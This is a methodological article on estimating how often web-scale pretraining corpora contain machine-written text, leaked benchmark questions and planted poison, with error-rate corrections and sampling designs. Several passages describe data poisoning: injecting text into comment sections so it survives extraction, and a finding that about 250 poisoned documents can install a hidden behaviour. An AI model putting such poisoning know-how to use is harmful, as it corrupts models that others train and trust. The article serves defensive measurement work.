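# Measuring rare contamination in web-scale training data

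## What counts as contamination of a training corpus

Large language models are trained mostly on text from the public web, called the training corpus. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The corpus is too large for people to read, so developers assemble it with automatic filters, which let through some text they did not mean to include. Contamination is the general term for such text, which may be the output of other language models, questions from tests used to grade models, or text that someone planted to change how a model behaves.

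Machine-written text was rare on the web until 2023, but Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawled pages with usable text contained some by August 2026. Test questions are much rarer, turning up in a few documents per million, and a few hundred planted documents can be enough to affect a model. This difference in frequency calls for different methods. A random sample of 10,000 documents would include about 2,400 with some machine-written text, which is enough to study, but most likely no test questions or planted text.

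### From web page to training text

Most web corpora begin with Common Crawl, a foundation that has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes the results. A crawl is a collection of pages gathered by a program, and each dated release of Common Crawl is called a snapshot. Visokay and colleagues count an average of 2.74 billion page captures per snapshot since 2019. Of these captures, 58% yield at least 500 characters of main text. The rest are login pages, menus and other pages with little to read.

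Common Crawl stores each page's HTML in WARC files and also offers extracted plain text in WET files. Many developers start from the WARC files and extract the text themselves, because the choice of extractor matters a great deal. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran several extractors over the same 10,000 WARC files. Resiliparse produced 279 billion tokens and Trafilatura 137 billion. Later filters narrow such a gap but don't close it. In *AICC* (2025), two extractors followed by identical filters left 372 billion and 317 billion tokens from the same snapshots.

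The extractor also determines which parts of a page can contaminate a corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) replaced readers' comments in captured pages with new text, and 71.9% of the replacements survived extraction. Text in automatically placed advertisements did not reach the extractor, because it does not appear in the text scraped from the page.

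Filtering and deduplication come next and remove most of the remaining documents. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a count at each step, starting with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots. Filtering removed pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages that a classifier did not recognise as English, leaving 38.8 billion. Exact deduplication, which keeps one copy of each identical text, reduced this to 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as one article under two different site headers, left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut long repeated passages and left 9.7 billion.

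Developers then decide how often the model should see each surviving document. The Olmo team scored documents for quality, discarded low scorers and allowed the best web text to appear up to seven times. The final mix holds 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every 80 at the start. Small favoured sources can grow. A set of mathematical web pages went from 34 billion tokens in the pool to 152 billion in the mix, so a test question in those pages would count between four and five times. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, describes a rule that repeats documents more if they were more widely copied. A document with two to five duplicates on the web gets a weight of 3, and one with more than a thousand gets a weight of 10. Deduplication first reduces a widely copied text to a single document, and the weighting then restores part of its influence.

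The contamination rate in a raw crawl can differ from the rate in the data a model trains on. Suppose that 10 of 100 crawled pages are machine-written and all different, while 60 of the 90 human-written pages are exact copies of the other 30. Deduplication leaves 40 pages and raises the machine-written share from 10% to 25%.

A short formula covers the general case. Let *p* be the contaminated share of documents in the crawl. Let *k* be the average number of training copies that a contaminated document yields, divided by the same average for a clean document. A document that the filters remove yields zero copies, and one that the mix repeats seven times yields seven. The contaminated share of the training documents is then

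*q* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

Studies of crawls measure *p*, the contaminated share of the crawl. The contaminated share of the training data, *q*, also depends on *k*, the factor by which the pipeline favours contaminated documents over others. If *p* is 24%, *q* is about 14% when *k* is one half and about 39% when *k* is 2. For a rare contaminant, *q* ≈ *kp*, so 4 documents per million become 28 per million when *k* is 7. We can therefore say hardly anything about a particular model's training data without an estimate of *k* for its pipeline.

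Graf and colleagues estimated how much text injected into comment sections would survive processing into a training corpus. Of 10,000 crawled pages, about 340 have a comment section that they could detect. If an attacker filled all of those sections, the injected text would survive extraction on about 244 pages, and about 13 of these, or 0.13% of the pages crawled, would also pass the language and quality filters. The filters account for about 70% of the loss after injection, and text extraction accounts for the rest.

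### The three contaminants

Machine-written text is text that a language model generated or substantially edited, including pages that a person drafted and a model revised. People count it as contamination because later models would otherwise pick up the style and conventions of earlier ones without anyone having chosen that.

Contamination here means machine-written text that arrives with the crawl as though a person had written it. It excludes synthetic text that developers add on purpose. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes pretraining on up to 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion are synthetic, consisting of worked solutions to mathematics problems, programming tasks, and rewritten web pages. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag nearly half of that corpus, but none of the deliberately added text would be contamination.

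A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a leaked benchmark item is one of those questions that appears in a training corpus, with or without its answer. Developers count leaked items because a model trained on the questions can score higher than its ability warrants. The *K2-Horizon* team lists three ways that items enter a corpus: web pages quote the questions, people build synthetic data from benchmark problems, and public datasets sometimes include the test portion of a benchmark.

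Planted text, or poison, is text that someone puts where it will be collected for a training corpus, in order to change the model trained on that corpus. It is counted for security reasons. According to Graf and colleagues, Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a hidden behaviour in a pretrained model. The definition depends on the writer's intention, which can't be reliably determined from the text. A thousand comments praising one car maker over another might be an attack on future models, advertising aimed at people, or the work of enthusiasts. A search can find the comments, but someone still has to argue that they were planted to change a model.

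The categories overlap. A machine-written study guide that reproduces an exam question belongs to two of them, so adding the separate rates to get a total would count it twice.

### One corpus, several rates

Prevalence is the true share of units that are contaminated, and it depends heavily on the choice of unit. For illustration, a hypothetical corpus has one billion documents and one trillion tokens. Its average document is 1,000 tokens long, slightly above the roughly 870 in the web collection of *K2-Horizon*. In this hypothetical corpus, 240 million documents (24%) are machine-written, 4,000 (4 per million) contain a benchmark item, and 250 are planted.

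These figures are illustrative, but studies have found numbers of the same order of magnitude. The 24% is the estimate for crawled pages, applied here as if *k* were 1. Gowtham and colleagues found benchmark matches in 243 of about 62 million documents, or 3.9 per million. The 250 is less well supported as a prevalence because it is a dose that worked in an experiment rather than a count from a real corpus.

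The planted documents are one in every four million. If each is an ordinary page with a planted comment of 50 tokens, the planted tokens number 12,500, or one in 80 million. The token rate is then a twentieth of the document rate, though both are correct. The two rates also differ in real corpora when contaminated documents are shorter or longer than average. In the web data of *K2-Horizon*, the lowest quality tier makes up 13% of documents and 6.5% of tokens, so a contaminant confined to that tier would look twice as common when measured by documents as by tokens.

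Counting by host, the named server that delivers a page, changes the result again. Suppose the invented corpus comes from ten million hosts, one of which is a content farm with a million machine-written pages. That farm supplies 0.1% of the documents but is one ten-millionth of the hosts. Pages on the real web are similarly concentrated. Visokay and colleagues found that the most central 0.001% of registered domains, each of which may group several hosts, held 2.7% of eligible pages in August 2026. A claim that some share of "websites" is machine-written could refer to documents or hosts.

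Leaked questions can also be counted as a share of the benchmark. Suppose the 4,000 affected documents in the invented corpus all quote from one benchmark of 10,000 questions. If each document quotes a different question, 40% of the benchmark has leaked, but if they all copy the same 20 questions, only 0.2% has. The document rate is 4 per million in both cases, yet the first leak could badly distort a score, while the second could barely change it.

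Published leakage figures can differ widely because some measure the share of benchmark questions affected and others the share of documents in the corpus. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a 2023 audit of Meta's Llama 2 in which over 16% of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, showed significant contamination. That share of questions is compatible with a rate of a few documents per million. The share of questions also depends on how much text was searched, because each additional document can only add matches. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), nine of twelve benchmarks matched on under 0.3% of their items, but the scan covered samples of at most a million documents from each corpus, so a scan of the full corpora would find the same share or a higher one.

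The numerator of a contamination rate also needs a definition. The 243 documents of Gowtham and colleagues correspond to 517 contaminated test items, because one page can quote several questions. The *K2-Horizon* team counts each matching pair of a document and a test item as one match, and reports 197,149 matches in 88,625 removed documents. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) grades each test entry by the share of its 50-character pieces that occur somewhere in the corpus. An entry is clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% to just under 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. Moving either threshold would change the reported contamination of the same corpus.

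A reported percentage also depends on which pages the denominator excludes. The 24% for machine-written text is a share of eligible pages, those with at least 500 characters of text. The same pages would be roughly 14% of all captures.

### How a check can be wrong

No check measures prevalence directly. A check only flags units, and it flags some clean ones and misses some contaminated ones. The table shows the results of running an imaginary detector of machine-written text on a random sample of 10,000 documents from the invented corpus.

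| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine-written | 1,800 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Human-written | 380 | 7,220 | 7,600 |
| Total | 2,180 | 7,820 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of contaminated units that the check flags, here 1,800 of 2,400, or 75%. Specificity is the share of clean units that it does not flag, here 7,220 of 7,600, or 95%. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, here 5%. Precision is the share of flagged units that are contaminated, here 1,800 of 2,180, or about 83%.

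Someone who runs the detector on real pages sees only the bottom row. The flagged share there is 21.8%, while the prevalence is 24%, because missed documents lower the flagged share and false alarms raise it. False alarms can outnumber missed documents, so the flagged share isn't a safe lower bound on the prevalence. Estimating the prevalence from it also requires the detector's sensitivity and specificity, which have to be measured separately, usually on texts whose origin is known.

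Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision changes with prevalence even when the check stays the same. Suppose someone ran a check for leaked benchmark items, with the same 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity, over the whole invented corpus. It would flag 3,000 of the 4,000 affected documents, along with about 50 million clean ones, so precision would fall from 83% to 0.006%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 3 per million.

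Searches for leaked items get close to such rates by looking for copied wording, but this makes them less sensitive. *K2-Horizon* required runs of eight matching tokens in a question, instead of its tool's default of five, and states that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated items.

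## How small a rate a check can detect

A measurement can miss a rare contaminant because the sample contains none of it, or because the check raises so many false alarms that the few real finds are hard to pick out. A larger sample fixes only the first problem, because false alarms increase in proportion to the number of documents examined.

### Sample size

Let *p* be the prevalence, and suppose someone examines *n* randomly drawn documents with a perfect check. Each document is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is

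1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of a hit, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must fall to 0.05. When *p* is small, this happens at about *n* = 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The invented corpus of the previous section has 250 planted documents in a billion, or one in four million, so a 95% chance of finding one requires sampling about 12 million documents. A sample of 10,000 would have a 0.25% chance of including one.

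The same equation gives a bound when a search finds nothing. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a sample of *n* documents would contain no hits less than 5% of the time, so zero hits put the rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications, for series of more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not one of 2%.

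Likewise, finding no leaked benchmark items in a sample of 10,000 documents rules out rates above 300 per million, but not the invented corpus's rate of 4 per million. The liver cancer study *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* applied the same 3/*n* bound to 981 RNA features that looked absent from healthy tissue. Under one criterion, the data supported that absence for only 8 of them.

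An imperfect check needs a larger sample. With sensitivity *s*, hits occur at a rate of *sp* instead of *p*, so the sample needed for one hit becomes 3/(*sp*) and the zero-hit bound becomes 3/(*ns*). At 75% sensitivity, the required sample rises from 12 million documents to 16 million.

One hit shows that contamination exists, but estimating its rate takes many more. The number of hits averages *np*, and for a rare contaminant its standard deviation is about √(*np*). The relative margin of error for a 95% interval is therefore about 1.96/√(*np*). Reducing it to 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 hits, however rare the contaminant is. At 4 per million, 96 hits take 24 million documents. For the planted documents, they take 384 million, more than a third of the corpus, and searching all of it would be simpler. Machine-written text is so common that about 300 documents are enough.

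These formulas assume that documents enter the sample independently. Someone who picks a thousand hosts and reads every page on them may examine millions of documents and still miss a leak confined to a few sites.

### False positives

An automatic check can often run over the whole corpus, which removes the sampling error. It doesn't remove the false positives. Let *f* be the false-positive rate and *r* the share of documents that the check flags. Contaminated documents contribute *sp* to that share and clean documents contribute *f*(1 − *p*), so on average

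*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) work through a case from Pinterest, where they estimate how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. With a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 0.9, a check of a million items flags 900 of the 1,000 that break the rules and 999 of the 999,000 clean ones. The raw count of 1,899 overstates the true count by about 90%. Perfect sensitivity would raise the overstatement to 100%, so for a rare contaminant the false-positive rate matters far more than the misses.

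Misses and false alarms cancel when *p* = *f*/(1 − *s* + *f*). For the detector in the previous section, with 75% sensitivity and 5% false positives, that happens at a prevalence of 17%. Its raw count is too high when prevalence is lower than that and too low when it is higher.

Solving the equation for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The detector in the previous section flagged 21.8% of documents, and (21.8 − 5)/(75 − 5) gives the true rate of 24%.

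The correction works there because there are not many more false alarms than true finds, but with planted text there are far more. In the 12-million-document sample, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 12,000 false flags, against about 3 true ones. Even if *f* were exactly 0.1%, the number of false flags would typically vary by chance by about 110 either way. If *f* were really 0.1001%, there would be 12 extra false flags, four times the number of true ones. Scanning the whole corpus doesn't help, as it would produce about a million false flags, give or take a thousand, and at most 250 true ones.

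The practical remedy is to inspect the documents that the check flags and count only the confirmed ones. Reading twelve thousand documents is a lot of work, but it is possible. The confirmed share can be modest. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), reviewers raised 147 suspected defects in the conversations of a chatbot that takes food and drink orders, and a second round of reviewers, told to try to refute each one, confirmed 85. Inspecting the flagged documents won't find contaminated ones that the check missed, however.

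Correcting an estimate for false positives isn't always worthwhile. Dobi and colleagues report the raw rate while false positives are negligible, and apply the correction once *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. They also tune their labelling model to lower false positives first, as long as sensitivity stays acceptable.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

The correction treats *s* and *f* as known, but in practice someone estimates them on documents whose status is known. Suppose there are *m*₁ contaminated documents and *m*₀ clean ones in that validation set. The variance of the corrected estimate is then approximately

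[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*s* − *f*)².

The three terms in the square brackets come from the main sample, the estimate of sensitivity and the estimate of the false-positive rate. When *p* is small, the sensitivity term is tiny because it is multiplied by *p*², but the false-positive term keeps nearly its full size.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a rapid HIV test. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infected people and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. The estimate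 would have been 5.7% with no false positives among those 32, and −1% with two.

A negative estimate can occur even when the algebra is correct. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) explains that the expected flagged share has to lie between the false-positive rate, *f*, and the sensitivity. If the observed share is below *f*, either this happened by chance or the estimated *f* doesn't apply to these documents. In a large sample, the second explanation is usually more likely.

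This problem has misled researchers before. In April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for demographics, they estimated the prevalence at 2.5% to 4.2%. Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed the unadjusted counts in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (2020), allowing for uncertainty in the specificity, which had been estimated from 401 tests, 399 of them correct. Their 95% interval for the prevalence was 0 to 1.8%, so the data were compatible with almost no infections.

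Symmetric intervals (the estimate plus or minus two standard errors) can be wrong in such cases. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) finds that the Santa Clara data give a probability distribution with a second peak at zero, which a symmetric approximation can miss. The variance formula has another defect, which matters especially for very specific checks. If a check flags none of the clean validation documents, the estimated *f* is zero and its term drops out, as if the false-positive rate were known exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding one imaginary correct result and one imaginary error to each validation group when calculating the interval. With 1,000 clean documents and no false flags, *f* then enters the calculation as about 0.1%, with a variance above zero.

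A weak check makes all these errors larger, because the whole expression is divided by (*s* − *f*)², which shrinks as the sensitivity approaches the false-positive rate. At *s* = *f*, the check flags contaminated and clean documents equally often, so the flagged share carries no information about prevalence. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a realistic example in which one language model graded another's answers to biology questions. The difference *s* − *f* was 0.094, with a 95% interval from −0.056 to 0.247. Dividing by 0.094 turns an error of one percentage point in the flagged share into an error of more than ten points in the estimated prevalence. The interval includes zero, so even the sign of the correction is uncertain.

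### How many clean documents a validation needs

The zero-hit rule also applies to false positives. If a check flags none of *m*₀ clean documents, its false-positive rate is below about 3/*m*₀ with 95% confidence. In a search for leaked items, about half the flags are right when the false-positive rate is 3 per million. Showing that the rate is below that level takes a million clean documents with no false flags. Estimating a false-positive rate to within 20% takes about 96 false flags, which means 96,000 clean documents if the rate is 0.1%.

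Most of the validation effort should therefore go into clean documents. Lee and colleagues derive the split that gives the shortest interval for a fixed number of labels. In the Pinterest example above, where the flagged share is 0.19%, their formula gives about 50 clean documents for each contaminated one.

When the contaminant is rare, almost any random page can serve as a clean document. The flagged share of a large random sample is then an approximate ceiling on *f*, and reading the flagged pages shows how many are false alarms. Machine-written text is too common for random pages to be treated as clean, so measuring a detector's false-positive rate requires pages known to be human-written, such as those captured before language models came into wide use. These pages should resemble the pages under study in language, length and subject, since error rates can differ between kinds of text.

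Many checks give each document a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. Setting a threshold for high specificity depends on the highest scores among clean documents, and a small sample contains few of these. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* reports simulations with a target specificity of 99.5% and a true prevalence of 5%. In one scenario, thresholds read directly off 50 samples gave corrected prevalence estimates with a typical error of 3.3 percentage points, and 200 samples reduced this to 2.1. Measuring the false-positive rate on the same documents used to set the threshold makes the result look better than it is, so it is safer to use different ones.

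### When a check flags nothing

If *r* is zero, the corrected estimate is −*f*/(*s* − *f*), which is zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with the ordering chatbot. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people found 23 defects, and no correction could have estimated the defect rate from that result. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and did not use the scores that an AI grader was giving the same conversations.

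A search of a training corpus can fail in the same way. A punctuation-handling bug could stop it from matching anything, and it would then return the same result as a working search of a clean corpus. The bound 3/(*ns*) is useful only if there is separate evidence that *s* is well above zero. In the chatbot case, the gate caught 0 of 23 defects, which put its sensitivity between 0 and 13%, and at 0 the bound is infinite.

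### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct a check is to label a random sample by hand and measure how far off the machine labels are on average. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the flagged share of a large sample. It then adds the average difference between human and machine labels in a smaller random sample that has both.

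Suppose the detector of machine-written text flags 21.8% of a million documents, and people label another 1,000 documents that the detector has also labelled. On average, they will find 60 machine-written documents that it missed and 38 human-written ones that it flagged. The difference is 22 in 1,000, or 2.2 percentage points. Adding this to 21.8% gives an estimate of 24% for the machine-written share, without requiring estimates of the detector's sensitivity or specificity.

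A refined version, PPI++, gives the machine labels more or less weight according to how informative they are. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that it reduces the number of human labels needed by a share of roughly *R*², the squared correlation between machine and human labels, provided that the machine-labelled sample is much larger. For yes-or-no labels,

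*R*² = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*)² / [*r*(1 − *r*)].

This comes to 0.52 for the detector of machine-written text. Estimating a prevalence of 24% to within one percentage point takes about 7,000 human labels without the detector and about 3,300 with it.

The saving nearly disappears when the contaminant is rare. For small *p*, *R*² is roughly sensitivity times precision. The previous section's check for leaked items has a precision of 0.006%, so it would save about 0.004% of the labels. Even with no false positives, its 75% sensitivity would only cut the 24 million human labels needed for a 20% margin to 6 million. A human-labelled sample of a thousand random documents will almost certainly contain no leaked item, so it can reveal the check's false positives but not its misses. Rare contaminants need a sample that over-represents suspicious documents, with weights to correct for this.

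For common contaminants, prediction-powered inference is usually more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that its variance in large samples is never higher than Rogan–Gladen's when the human-labelled documents are a random sample of the same population. In simulations with 60% sensitivity and specificity, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. However, the simulated prevalences ranged from 10% to 90%, far above the rates of leaked or planted text.

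The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over the prediction-powered estimate when the validation set isn't a random sample. Lee and colleagues simulated a population with a true rate of 50% and varied the rate in the validation set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but the prediction-powered one did not. This matters for rare contaminants because a validation set has to contain far more contaminated documents than a random sample would. The correction assumes that the check's error rates are the same in the validation set and the data being measured. In Fiedler's simulations of comparisons between two models, reusing error rates gave worse results than no correction when the rates differed enough.

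Neither method accounts for reuse of the labelled documents. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that intervals become too narrow if the same labels are used both to train the predictor and to correct it. Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the chatbot's conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but only 8 conversations were marked defective by both.

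### Measuring sensitivity with seeded documents

Measuring a check's sensitivity requires contaminated documents, and a random sample contains almost none of the rare kinds. Teams therefore usually write or copy several hundred contaminated documents, insert them into a copy of the data, run the check exactly as they would on the real corpus, and count how many of the inserted documents it flags. They use a copy to keep the seeded test questions or poison out of the data that trains a model.

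A few hundred seeded documents are enough to estimate a check's sensitivity. If the check finds 180 of 200, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That uncertainty changes the corrected prevalence by about 5% of its value, which is small compared with the other errors in measuring a rare contaminant.

The measured sensitivity depends on where in the pipeline the seeds are added. Seeds added to finished text test only the check, while seeds added to the raw HTML also test whether the text survives extraction. Graf and colleagues measured 71.9% survival for comments. At that rate, a check that finds 90% of what reaches it would find about 65% of what was on the pages. The 90% figure is the right sensitivity for estimating contamination in the extracted text, and the 65% figure is right for estimating it in the crawl.

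Seeded documents may also be easier to find than real ones. The simplest seed is an exact copy of a test question, but real leaks include paraphrases, translations and questions broken up by page layout. Someone planting text may also word it to avoid the patterns that searches look for. Suppose that 60% of real leaks are exact copies, of which a search finds 95%, and the rest are paraphrases, of which it finds 10%. The search's true sensitivity is 61%. A team that seeds only exact copies will measure a sensitivity of 95% and underestimate the prevalence by more than a third.

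Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the chatbot's AI grader. It was better at detecting faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than faults that depended on earlier turns, such as an item wrongly added to the cart. A test with only single-reply faults would have made the grader look much better than it was.

Seeding several kinds of contamination and reporting the check's sensitivity to each helps. The mix of kinds among real cases is still unknown, because the known cases are the ones that some check has already found. Even a few real examples found by a different method, such as a reader's report, are a useful test. If the check misses many of them, the seeded examples were probably too easy to detect.

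### Requirements for each contaminant

The table applies these formulas to the invented corpus. The sample sizes assume a perfect check. The required specificity keeps the number of false flags to at most a tenth of the number of contaminated documents. The last column gives how many clean documents a check must process without a false flag to establish that specificity with 95% confidence. A check that falls short of that specificity can still be useful if people inspect everything it flags.

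| Contaminant | Rate | Sample for a 95% chance of one hit | Sample to estimate the rate to within 20% | Specificity needed | Clean documents to establish it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine-written text | 24% | 11 | 300 | 96.8% | 95 |
| Leaked benchmark items | 4 per million | 750,000 | 24 million | 99.99996% | 7.5 million |
| Planted text | 1 per 4 million | 12 million | 384 million | 99.9999975% | 120 million |

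## Choosing which documents to examine

The sample sizes so far assume that every document is equally likely to be selected. Someone who knows where contamination is likely can sample those places more often and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The labelling this saves depends mainly on how much of the contamination lies outside the places that look suspicious.

### Simple random sampling

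The contaminated share of a simple random sample estimates the prevalence without weights. The sample requires only a list to draw from, such as the index of page addresses that Common Crawl publishes for each snapshot. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a survey of machine-written websites, selected hosts by a cryptographic hash of their names, so anyone can repeat the draw and get the same hosts.

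Random sampling is worthwhile when the contaminant is common, or when people will later use the same sample to answer other questions. The number of documents to examine rises quickly as prevalence falls, because an estimate to within 20% always requires finding about 96 contaminated documents. A small random sample is also a useful check on other designs, because it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where the contamination is.

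### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the documents into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If stratum *h* holds a share *W*ₕ of all documents and a share *p̂*ₕ of its sample is contaminated, the estimated prevalence is the weighted average

*p̂* = Σ *W*ₕ *p̂*ₕ.

The variance of the stratified estimate is Σ *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ, where *W*ₕ is the stratum's share of all documents, *p*ₕ is its contamination rate, and *n*ₕ is the number of its documents examined. Proportional allocation assigns labels in proportion to stratum size. Neyman allocation minimises the variance by making *n*ₕ proportional to *W*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). It assigns more labels to strata that are large or that mix clean and contaminated documents, and fewer to strata that are nearly all one or the other.

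Suppose a detector gives high scores to 10% of pages, and 40% of those pages are machine-written, compared with 1% of the rest, so 4.9% of all pages are machine-written. With 1,000 labels, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Labels on high-score pages | Labels on other pages | Standard error (percentage points) | Random labels for the same precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random | about 100 | about 900 | 0.68 | 1,000 |
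| Proportional | 100 | 900 | 0.57 | 1,400 |
| Neyman | 354 | 646 | 0.44 | 2,400 |

Neyman allocation depends on the prevalence in each stratum, which is unknown in advance, so the usual solution is to label a small pilot sample from each. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this on 1.7 million news-site comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. A keyword filter removed some of the comments, and 4.1% of the rest were toxic. Estimating that rate to within 20% took 2,247 labels with random sampling, and about 940 with eight strata based on a classifier's scores and 50 pilot labels in each. The best possible strata and allocation would have required only 353 labels, but finding them in practice would require knowing the labels beforehand.

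The saving was smaller outside the simulation. Wei and colleagues estimated the rate of personal attacks in six Reddit forums, using a classifier trained on a different forum. Stratification reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%.

If a pilot finds no contaminated documents in a stratum, the stratum's estimated variance is zero and Neyman allocation assigns it no more labels, even though it may contain some contamination. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues add one imaginary contaminated document and one imaginary clean one to each stratum. Hochberg, Scovel and colleagues, in *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility*, show how easily a stratum can look pure. They wanted to know how many of 45,820 items in an electronic edition of the US *Federal Register* were real documents rather than title pages, indexes and the like. A short script sorted the items into two strata,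 and the first 200 items they read were all in the correct stratum. They then read another 200 and found two in the wrong one.

The 95% interval was about 3,140 documents wide with a random sample of 200 and 919 wide with the stratified sample. Part of that reduction came from using a researcher's prior opinion about each stratum. Without it, the stratified sample gave an interval 1,244 documents wide.

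For very rare contaminants, stratification helps much less than these examples suggest. In the invented corpus, suppose a score puts 3,000 of the 4,000 leaked documents into a stratum of one million and leaves the other 1,000 among the remaining 999 million. Estimating the prevalence to within 20% then takes 6.7 million labels, compared with 24 million for random sampling. About 95% of those 6.7 million labels go to the low-score stratum, where one document in a million is contaminated, so the documents the score misses largely determine how many labels are needed.

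### Hosts first, then pages

Two-stage sampling draws a sample of hosts, then a sample of pages within each selected host. It is useful when several pages from one host are easier to obtain than the same number from different hosts, or when the hosts themselves are of interest. Visokay and colleagues used a version of it in their web study, sampling domains instead of hosts.

A page's chance of selection is its host's chance of selection multiplied by the page's chance within that host. Suppose someone draws 10,000 of the invented corpus's ten million hosts with equal chances and takes ten pages from each. A page on a ten-page host has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, while a page on the million-page content farm has a 1 in 100 million chance and so, if selected, must get 100,000 times the weight. Drawing hosts in proportion to their number of pages avoids such extreme weights, because every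 page then has roughly the same chance.

Pages on a host tend to resemble each other, so ten pages from one host carry less information than ten pages from ten hosts. The design effect measures the loss. It is the variance under the actual design divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. With *m* pages from each host, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Here *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. It is 0 if pages on the same host are no more alike than pages on different hosts, and 1 if each host is entirely clean or entirely contaminated.

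If *ρ* is 0.5, sampling ten pages from each of 1,000 hosts gives a design effect of 5.5, so the 10,000 pages carry about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. Sampling 100 pages from each host raises the total to 100,000 pages, but these are equivalent to only about 1,980 independent ones. The limit for 1,000 hosts is 1,000/*ρ*, or 2,000, independent pages, so adding hosts works much better than adding pages from the same hosts.

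Contamination on the web clusters in this way. He and Govindan classified 20.9% of the hosts they sampled from early 2026 as mostly machine-written, and many of these hosts shared an owner. Near-duplicate pages add to the clustering. Nearly a quarter of the recent pages that passed the study's length and quality filters had more than half of their text repeated elsewhere on the same host.

Hosts also differ greatly in size. Noonan (2026) shows in *The Exceedance Design Effect* that *m* should then be the size-weighted mean, the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Suppose a sample includes every page on 100 hosts, of which 99 have ten pages and one has 1,000. The ordinary mean is about 20 pages, but the size-weighted mean is about 507. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 1,990 pages provide about as much information as 8 independent pages, whereas using the ordinary mean would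 give 190. The formula also assumes that large hosts are no more likely to be contaminated than small ones, which may be false for content farms. Limiting the number of pages per host reduces the problem.

The value of *ρ* depends on what is being estimated. In a document collection that Noonan analysed, the same 1,000 rows gave as much information as 217 independent rows for estimating the median score and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A *ρ* measured for machine-written text therefore can't be reused for leaked questions, or even for the same detector with a different threshold. It should be calculated from the yes-or-no labels, because the correlation between raw scores can be very different.

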